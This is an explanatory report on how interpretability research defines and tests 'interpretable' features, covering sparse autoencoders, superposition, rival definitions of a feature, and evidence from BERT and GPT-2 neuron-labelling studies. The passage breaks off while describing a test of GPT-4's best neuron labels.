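# What "interpretable" means in interpretability research, and how published papers check it

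## Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Engineers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but they do not write the computation it carries out, and nobody can simply read that computation off the network's many millions of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term mechanistic interpretability for work that examines these internal computations rather than only the outputs. In much of this work, researchers look for features, which are internal signals that stand for something a person could name, such as a language or a kind of document. Papers now report thousands or millions of interpretable features, many of them found with a tool called the sparse autoencoder. Researchers disagree about what "interpretable"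 means in these reports and what evidence should support the claim.

### Neurons and directions

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new lists from the old ones by multiplying with learned weights and applying a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers per token, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

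Researchers can study a layer one neuron at a time by looking at the inputs that raise each neuron's activation. These inputs sometimes share a clear theme, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

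A concept may still be represented cleanly in such a layer, along a direction that is not a neuron's axis. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each neuron, for instance 0.6 to one and 0.8 to another. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the results gives the strength of the signal along that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which all the other neurons have zero weight. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest example of how feature directions can differ from neuron axes. Two features initially lie along the axes of two neurons, so each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

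Bricken and colleagues found a direction that tracks Arabic script in a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, although no single neuron tracks it. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. At least 27 neurons contribute to the direction with a weight of 0.1 or more, and the neuron whose activity matches it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers looked at the twenty strongest examples for every neuron, they found only one example containing Arabic, so studying the model one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic signal.

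### The superposition hypothesis

A space with 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using a separate direction for each feature, with directions that overlap. A readout along one direction therefore also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present, which researchers call interference. Interference stays small if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input.

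Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network stores two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either absent (0) or present (1), in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only $f_1$ is present, $h$ is 1; if only $f_2$ is present, $h$ is −1. Applying ReLU to $h$ returns $f_1$, and applying it to $-h$ returns $f_2$. This fails only when both features are present, because $h$ is then 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature is independently present in one input out of a hundred, both are present in one out of ten thousand. Without a nonlinear step such as ReLU, the best readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

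Two dimensions can hold three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours. In the version that Shi and colleagues analyse, a single active feature produces negative values on the other two readouts, which ReLU sets to zero, so recovery is exact. When all three features are equally active, they cancel out, and no readout can distinguish this from no features being active.

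In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on features they had chosen and found that the networks stored sparse features in this overlapping way. They also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for the superposition hypothesis than they may seem. The rotated pair above is one example, and Bricken and colleagues give another. In theirs, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and four features that never occur together each call for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training would favour the polysemantic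 neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis holds, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers want to recover that list from the activations alone. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder solves it approximately with little computation.

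Researchers first run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one place in it. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion of them. The language model itself does not change. They then train a second, much simpler network on the recordings. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and computes one number for each of a large set of units called latents:

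$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a list of learned offsets. There are usually many more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues used 4,096 latents for 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely, and 131,072 in their largest run. ReLU sets every negative result to zero, so a latent can be fully off.

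The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activation from the latents:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each latent owns one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and that column is its direction in the activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, adds up the results and adds a constant offset. Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

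$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' values, which discourages having many of them active at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A count of active latents would express the aim more directly, but it changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Barez and colleagues explain that designers usually hold every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could shrink all its latents and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making it any sparser. Some later designs drop the penalty. The TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input and sets the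 rest to zero.

In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has three latents with zero offsets. The latents, named "French", "dog" and "legal" after the text that activates them, have directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The layer produces the activation (5, 4).

| Latent | Encoder weights | Result for (5, 4) | After ReLU | Contribution to the rebuilt activation |
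|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 | 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1.25) | 5 | 5 | 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) |
| legal | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (5, 4), so the reconstruction is perfect. The first neuron's value of 5 combines 2 from "French" and 3 from "dog". With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the error is 0 and the penalty is 0.7, so the loss is 0.7.

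If the autoencoder instead has a single latent whose direction points at (5, 4), a value of about 6.4 on that latent rebuilds the activation just as well, and the penalty drops to 0.64. On this input, the loss is lower with one latent for "French text about a dog" than with separate latents for French and for dogs. Which solution training reaches depends on how often French and dogs occur together and on how many latents are available. The loss contains no term for what the language model does with French or with dogs.

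### What a good reconstruction shows

The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An autoencoder that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one scores 1. At 0.71, the squared error that remains is 29% of the activations' total spread around their average.

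Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder with only a few active latents per input can score well without learning the right directions. They used artificial activations, for which they knew the right directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four current autoencoder designs, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, which nobody can do for a real model. They counted a true direction as recovered if some latent's direction came close to it.

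When some features were common and most were rare, as seems to be the case in real models, all four autoencoder designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. The TopK design recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all for the most frequent features. A researcher who saw only the explained variance could not have told which autoencoder had done better. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while the other three recovered almost none (3 out of 3,200 in one case) despite an explained variance of about 0.67. These percentages may not carry over to language models, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another and real features do not.

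Explained variance also doesn't measure which parts of the activations the network uses. Squared error gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, and these may not matter to the output. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Braun and co-authors in which a standard autoencoder used 593 latents for directions near one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed what the model wrote.

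The part of the activations that an autoencoder leaves out can considerably affect a model's predictions. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Latents, features and the missing answer key

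Given these results, this report needs two words where many papers use one. From here on, a latent is a unit of a trained sparse autoencoder, and a feature is something that the network itself is supposed to represent. A latent may match a feature, a fragment of one, a blend of several, or nothing in the network at all. Sharkey and colleagues note that authors often choose "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings. Rival definitions of "feature" are part of the dispute. Bricken and colleagues call the units of their autoencoder features, and write "true features", in quotation marks, for what the network contains. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the model that has a causal bearing on a concept, but also use the word for whatever an autoencoder returns.

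An autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 34 million latents, about 12 million of which were ever active. Shi and colleagues point out that such figures reflect the size of the autoencoder someone chose to train, not the number of features in the model.

On artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues could check their autoencoders against the known features. This check isn't possible for a real language model, because nobody knows which features it contains, how many there are, or whether all of them are directions. Mathematical guarantees that dictionary learning will find the right directions rest on assumptions about how the activations arose, and Shi and colleagues stress that a recognisable latent is no evidence that those assumptions hold.

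Every check on a real model is therefore indirect. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would show whether their autoencoder was working, but reported finding none that was satisfactory. Instead, they read examples to see whether the latents made sense, counted how many latents were active and how often, measured the reconstruction error, and experimented on toy models with known features. Other researchers score how well a short description predicts when a latent is active, or change a latent's value and see what the model then writes. A latent can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. For example, a description may accurately predict when a latent is active even though the model doesn't use that latent.

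Bricken and colleagues checked their Arabic latent token by token against Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every written character and so determines whether text is in Arabic script. They found a correlation of 0.74. They say that they picked such cases because they are easy to check, and that most latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no comparable test. The Arabic latent did not activate on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent for Arabic script was active in exactly those places. Comparing latents with Unicode cannot show whether the network has one feature for Arabic, which the autoencoder split up, or several.

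## What researchers mean when they call a feature interpretable

Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that tracks Arabic script well, but nobody knows whether the network has one feature for Arabic or several. Some researchers would call the latent interpretable because a person can read the examples that activate it most strongly and see what they share. Others would first want to know whether the network uses it. Researchers disagreed about this before they began using sparse autoencoders on language models.

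### Aims and evidence

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. He concluded that it had no settled meaning and that authors used it for several aims. Some wanted models that people could trust. Others wanted clues about causes in the world, assurance that a model would still work in new conditions, useful information for human decision-makers, or a way to check decisions for fairness.

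Evidence for one aim may not help with another. If trust means confidence that a model predicts accurately, a good test score is enough and interpretation adds nothing. Lipton contrasts this with a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed treatment would have treated them less aggressively, removing the reason for their lower risk. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients could not reveal this problem.

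Lipton also distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives information about a trained model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. One form of transparency requires every part of a model to have an intuitive explanation. A typical post-hoc explanation is a sentence from a second model trained to imitate human explanations. Such a sentence can be plausible without describing how the first model reached its decision.

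Work with sparse autoencoders combines transparency with post-hoc explanation. The autoencoder splits an activation into parts, which is a step towards transparency. A person or a language model then labels each latent with a short description, which is a post-hoc explanation. Lipton advised that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition, and that a post-hoc claim should state its objective and provide evidence that the explanation achieves it.

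Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked what that evidence should be. They found that some authors showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as one with few terms, and then looked for the best model of that type. Both approaches relied to a large extent on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation:

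- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and researchers compare the results with those from explanations that other people wrote.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, or predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and a formal measure such as sparsity stands in for the quality of the explanation.

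Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, though they also accept such measures for methods that are still immature. The sparsity penalty in an autoencoder's loss is a formal measure. The label score, which measures how well a label predicts when a neuron or latent is active, is also a formal measure if a language model makes the predictions, but it is a human-grounded test if a person makes them. A high score doesn't show in either case that the label would help anyone with a real task.

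### Competing definitions of a feature

Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that papers call features: single neurons, directions in activation space, the units of a sparse autoencoder (now the most common usage), and the nodes of a circuit, which is a part of a network that researchers have causally linked to some behaviour.

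All four are parts of a network, but people also use "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate these uses with a distinction from philosophy. The vehicle is the internal signal, and the content is what the signal represents. The Golden Gate Bridge is easy to understand as content, but researchers still need evidence that a particular direction in a network represents it.

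*Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions of a feature and finds problems with all of them.

Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad. "Cat" and "car" look like features, but the sum of the two signals, which is also a function of the input, looks like a mixture. The definition also leaves out the observation that made features interesting, which is that the same ones seem to form reliably in different networks.

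Under another definition, a property is a feature only if people can understand it. This excludes any property a network has learned but people haven't discovered. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, relied on a chemical structure unknown to chemists, that structure would not be a feature until somebody understood it.

"Toy Models of Superposition" uses a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in vision models above a certain size. The paper concedes that this definition is "slightly circular". A researcher must already know what counts as one property to decide whether a neuron in the larger network is dedicated to one property or responds to a mixture. A footnote adds that the definition is unhelpful for features that researchers have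 only hypothesised or observed in superposition, which is the much more common case. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find these features. The paper advises against settling on a definition too early.

### The circularity problem

Authors still define features as things people can understand, despite the AlphaFold objection. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines them as "any interpretable properties or characteristics encoded in neurons". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as "human-interpretable properties that are encoded by model activations", and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines them as directions "corresponding to interpretable concepts".

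Under any of these definitions, all of a network's features are interpretable, because anything uninterpretable does not count as a feature. Suppose a reader can label 300 of an autoencoder's 1,000 latents. Only those 300 are features, so 100% of its features are interpretable. The same is true of a much worse autoencoder in which only 20 of 1,000 latents can be labeled. The percentages differ only if the researcher divides by all the latents, which gives 30% and 2%.

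A defender can reply that the definition only states what the authors are looking for, and that whether a network contains such features is still an empirical question. This reply is fair if a paper reports how many latents it examined, how it chose them and how many it couldn't label, but not if it calls every latent a feature and treats them all as interpretable by definition.

Defining a feature without reference to human understanding removes the circularity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. A signal does not meet this definition if it combines independent patterns that happen to occur together, or mixes patterns that never occur together. A feature need not make sense to people. Bereska and Gavves point to adversarial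 examples, in which an imperceptible change to an image makes a network give a different answer. Some researchers take these as evidence of features that are meaningful to networks but not to people.

Barez and colleagues similarly define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised in different contexts, whether or not it has a natural description in human terms.

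Under definitions like these, the claim that a feature is interpretable can be false, so it is worth testing. But the researcher now has the difficult task of showing that a latent cannot be broken down any further. Larger autoencoders often split a smaller autoencoder's latent into several narrower ones, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers lack a principled way to choose between the results.

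### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis is the view that features can explain essentially everything a network does. It assumes that everything a network represents corresponds to a direction in its activation space, and that each of these directions stands for something a person can understand on its own. If both assumptions are true, a long enough list of labelled features would completely describe the network.

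*Toy Models of Superposition* comes close to this view. It hypothesises that networks can widely be described in terms of independently understandable features. It also notes that someone with a full list of a network's features could easily say that the network has no "deceptive behaviour" feature, but adds that this is not quite the guarantee researchers want.

Considerable evidence supports the weaker claim that networks represent many interesting things as directions, but there are several arguments against extending that claim to all of them.

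Concepts have no natural size. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. Suppose a network uses 20 directions to represent ten colours and ten shapes, and combines them to represent 100 coloured shapes. A large autoencoder could learn a separate latent for each combination, and every latent would be easy to label. The list of latents would be five times as long as the list of directions, and it wouldn't show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

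Some signals may have a clear role in a computation without corresponding to anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step keeps a counter, and a network might do something similar. Someone reading the texts on which this counter is high might find no common theme, because the counter makes sense only as part of the procedure.

A system can also behave as if it knew something without having a separate internal signal for it. AlphaZero, a chess program, chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations, so its preference for a move may depend on the whole search, with no single signal representing the reason. Similarly, a network could pursue a goal through many small tendencies, and a list of its features would not include the goal.

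Supporters of feature-finding can reply that most of their work doesn't depend on the strong hypothesis. A researcher looking for a worrying feature can find it in an incomplete list. The objections matter mainly when someone concludes from a list that something is absent. They also cast doubt on judging every latent by its examples alone, since a latent that acts as a counter would look like a failure under that test.

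### Features and units of computation

A related objection is that features can correctly describe a network's behaviour without being the units it computes with. Imagine a network that sends a company's letters to one of four desks, for French orders, French complaints, German orders and German complaints. It might have one signal for the language and another for the purpose, and combine them in a later layer, or it might have a separate signal for each desk. A researcher could also describe it with a list of all the letters and their desks. All three descriptions can give the correct desk for every letter in a test set.

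As with the single latent for French text about a dog, the sparsity penalty can favour four latents even if the network uses two signals. The four latents would still be useful, because if the network treats all French complaints alike, a researcher can check it group by group instead of letter by letter. But if a Spanish complaint arrives, a network with a separate signal for purpose might still register it as a complaint, and the four-latent description gives no reason to expect this.

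Williams and colleagues question the objection's assumption that a network has one true set of units. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single event or explain it through the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither account describes the only real mechanism. Williams and colleagues therefore propose judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

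This is a good answer to the demand for a unique set of features, but it does not make all descriptions equally good, because one description of the network can pass the Spanish letter test while another fails it. A researcher who relies on this answer also has to say what the features are for, much as Lipton asked.

### Concepts without words

Researchers usually label features with ordinary words, which may not fit what a network represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that machines' concepts differ from people's. They discuss a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017. Its activity correlated reasonably well with positive or negative sentiment in a standard dataset. They write that "sentiment" was not a bad label, but that it encourages readers to assume the neuron treats sentiment as people do.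 A new word would remind readers that the neuron's concept probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has worked out. Researchers are also biased towards finding human-like concepts, which makes familiar labels more tempting.

If Hewitt and colleagues are right, a label can hide the difference between a human concept and a similar one in the network, or there may be no word to use as a label. People may still be able to understand a concept they have no word for. Hewitt and colleagues describe work by Schut and co-authors, who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

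As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word was meant to capture what Gemma itself treats as a good response. To train it, they had Gemma score several of its own responses to each instruction, then tied the word to the highest-scoring ones.

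They then asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense and responses that were "extremely not" good. Gemma gave the first group an average score of 3.8 and the second 3.2, though it strongly tends to give 4 out of 5. For a tiramisu recipe, the "good" response was effusive, and the "not good" one was a refusal to provide unsafe recipes. The experiment shows that a new word can represent a model's preference. It only weakly supports the claim that ordinary language can't describe that preference, since the ordinary word "effusive" describes the "good" response.

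The best reply to the vocabulary argument is that a longer description can replace a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. They also reject the idea that the gap between human and model concepts will close as models improve, because a model with superhuman abilities would probably have more concepts that people lack. Even if long descriptions work, the short labels that papers attach to latents may still be inaccurate. Researchers can measure how far a particular label departs from its latent by checking the label's predictions on new inputs.

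### Seven readings of "interpretable"

The disputes above involve at least seven different claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Some of that evidence comes from three tools:

- A random control runs the same method on something that has learned nothing, such as a network with random weights, to see what score arises without learning.
- A seed is the number that fixes the random starting point of a training run or an evaluation. Changing it lets researchers check whether a result depends on chance.
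- An intervention changes an activation by hand, by removing, replacing or amplifying it, so that researchers can watch what the network then does.

| Reading | Claim about a latent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Named | A person can say what it responds to | Readers examine inputs that activate it and agree on a label |
| One concept | It is monosemantic: it responds to one concept only | Examples from its whole range of activity, including weak activity, and a stated rule for what counts as one concept |
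| Predictive label | Its label predicts when it is active | A label score on new inputs, including cases that are easy to confuse |
| Learned | It reflects something the network acquired in training | A clearly better result than in a random control |
| Recurring | It appears again after retraining | Matching latents from several seeds |
| Used | The network's output depends on it | Interventions, with changes to other directions for comparison |
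| Useful | It helps somebody do a task | Better results with it than without it, and than with a simpler method |

These meanings of "interpretable" apply to neurons and other directions as well as to latents. A paper that claims that a feature recurs after retraining should state whether retraining meant training a new autoencoder on the same network or training a new network.

### An invented latent for legal language

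Suppose a researcher reads the 20 examples that activate a latent most strongly and finds that they all come from contracts, statutes and court rulings. Other readers agree on the label "legal language", so the latent is **named**.

The researcher then picks 100 random examples from all the texts that activate the latent, even weakly. Forty are legal texts, 35 are insurance letters and university regulations, and 25 are hymns that repeat the word "shall". Legal language is therefore not the **one concept** that the latent responds to. Widening the label to "formal rules" would cover the letters and regulations, but not the hymns.

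The researcher tests whether the latent has a **predictive label** by giving a language model the label and asking it to predict whether the latent is active on new passages. The test has 50 passages with strong activity and 50 with none. The language model is right about 49 of the active passages and 48 of the inactive ones, for a score of 97%. The researcher then replaces the strongly active passages with 50 from the latent's whole range of activity. Only 20 of these are legal texts, and the language model identifies those but misses the other 30. Its score on this harder test is 68%, compared with 50% for guessing "inactive" every time.

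Even the 97% score would not show that the latent reflects something the network learned. Legal texts are full of words such as "hereby" and "plaintiff", and an autoencoder might pick up on them in a network with random weights. If an autoencoder trained on such a network also produces a "legal language" latent that scores near 97%, the score is not evidence of learning.

When the researcher retrains the autoencoder with a new seed, it has one latent for contracts and another for court rulings, but none for legal language in general. The original latent is not **recurring**, at least in this pair of runs.

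Next, the researcher sets the latent to zero while the language model continues a contract, and the text barely changes. This suggests that the model doesn't use the latent to write contracts, although it could be relying on other signals that carry the same information.

A law firm might still find the latent **useful** for picking out contracts from its incoming documents, but the latent adds nothing if a search for "hereby" works equally well.

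### Which readings imply which

The only straightforward implication is that a latent with a predictive label is also named. A named latent can lack a predictive label, because a label based on the strongest examples can be wrong about the rest, as with the legal latent.

A predictive label doesn't show that a latent responds to one concept. If a latent is active on both court rulings and chess openings, the label "court rulings or chess openings" can predict its activity perfectly. A latent can also respond to one concept that has no short name, in which case it may have no predictive label.

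Finding similar latents every time a researcher trains an autoencoder doesn't prove that the network learned them. Some patterns come from the text itself and could produce similar latents in every run, even on a random network. An intervention doesn't prove learning either, because changing an activation in a random network can also change its output. Conversely, a latent that disappears when the researcher retrains the autoencoder may still have captured something the network uses. In the example with coloured shapes, one run could find colours and shapes separately while another finds their combinations.

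Networks may also learn information they do not use. Williams and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Some researchers described this as finding the model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that information counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Later researchers responded by adding interventions.

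Whether readers can name part of a model's computation is independent of whether the model uses it. The legal latent has a name but makes little difference to the contract. Readers may be unable to name a counter inside a computation from its examples, even though removing it could ruin the output. This counter is not a feature under definitions that require features to be interpretable. It could be one under Bereska and Gavves's definition, which only requires that it can't be split into simpler independent parts.

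## Labels written from the strongest examples: BERT and GPT-2 neurons

The quickest way to name a neuron or latent is to read the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. These inputs can be unrepresentative, as they were for the invented "legal language" latent. Researchers have found the same problem in real networks, both when people read the examples and when a language model did.

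### A neuron whose meaning changed with the texts

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each position in this list as a neuron and looked for neurons with a clear meaning. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, they listed the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most strongly.

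On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about what particular songs mean. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a plan for a football stadium or an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only the Quora questions would have had good reason to label this a song neuron, and no sign that the label was wrong.

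To learn how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues read many sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set, and noted any property that the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which collection each set came from, but not whether it contained top examples or sentences drawn at random. Some of the top examples belonged to random directions instead of neurons.

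| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 neurons) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 directions) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on a pattern far less often in random sentences than in the top examples, so they weren't simply imagining patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a theme among the top examples is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of the network. It also isn't evidence that the neuron has one stable meaning, since the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

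The comparison with random directions shows only that BERT's neurons had no advantage over other directions in this test. It is not a full random control, because BERT had learned from text and any direction through its activations could reflect some of that learning.

### Why the top of the list misleads

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes, two of which concern BERT's activation space. First, the collections occupy different regions of this space, and a linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. Second, sentences close together in the space tend to resemble one another, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to have something in common.

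Sorting addresses by latitude gives a similar result. In a list of French addresses, the ten northernmost are all near Dunkirk, while in a list of Italian addresses they are all in German-speaking Alpine villages. A reader who saw only these addresses might label the first ordering "the Channel coast" and the second "German speakers". Both labels fit the top addresses but miss that the lists are sorted by latitude.

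Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the second cause by comparing the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours in the whole space. The more these two sets of distances overlap, the more the top sentences look like an ordinary cluster of similar sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the rest. The difference supports the explanation, though both values are small.

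The third cause is variation between annotators. One found about 0.6 patterns per direction and another found 1.6 (a direction could have several).

A few unusual sentences were also top examples for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others made up 48% of all the top examples. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10%, so these outliers did not cause it.

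BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In a single collection, chance alone would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. Between 23% and 30% of pairs had one, depending on the collection, and 1.9% had one in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. The words with the most trends were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", which someone reading ten sentences for a theme would probably overlook.

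Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections of text. Their evidence comes from a small sample of neurons in the last layer of one model, and they looked at two earlier layers only informally.

### GPT-4 as the reader

People cannot read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label all 307,200 neurons in the part of GPT-2 XL that it studied, in three steps.

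1. **Explain.** The researchers ran a large body of text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the details: 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, of which GPT-4 saw the five with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 then wrote a short label.
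2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 received the label and new excerpts, without the neuron's real activations, and predicted the activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron's real activations on "She flew to Paris on Monday" are 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 and 1, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0 from the label "cities". The correlation between the two sets of numbers is 0.99, although the label doesn't account for the weak response to "Monday".

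In *Automated Interpretability*, their lecture notes on the paper, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the more demanding test that the correlation stood in for. Researchers replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measure how much GPT-2's output changes. The score is 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation. This test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

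Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, and described most of those neurons as not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 for one layer, on excerpts that mixed each neuron's strongest examples with random ones. When Lee and colleagues reran the method on random neurons, with GPT-4 writing the labels and a weaker model simulating the activations, the average was 0.12.

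Bills and colleagues also searched the same layer for directions that GPT-4 could label well, adjusting each direction to raise its score. The average score rose to 0.718. This increase is weaker evidence that the directions are meaningful than it looks, because they reported the same score that the search optimised.

OpenAI acknowledged the method's limits. A short label cannot capture a neuron with complicated behaviour, and a label that fits one body of text may fail on another. The labels also describe only the inputs a neuron responds to. A neuron that is active on full stops might make the network start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit either case equally well.

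### Testing the best labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether labels that score 0.8 or more are reliable. It used a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 labels that scored this high, the top 0.6% of all labels.

They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the label and on nothing else. The claim fails if the neuron is inactive on something that fits the label (a false alarm) or active on something that doesn't (a miss).

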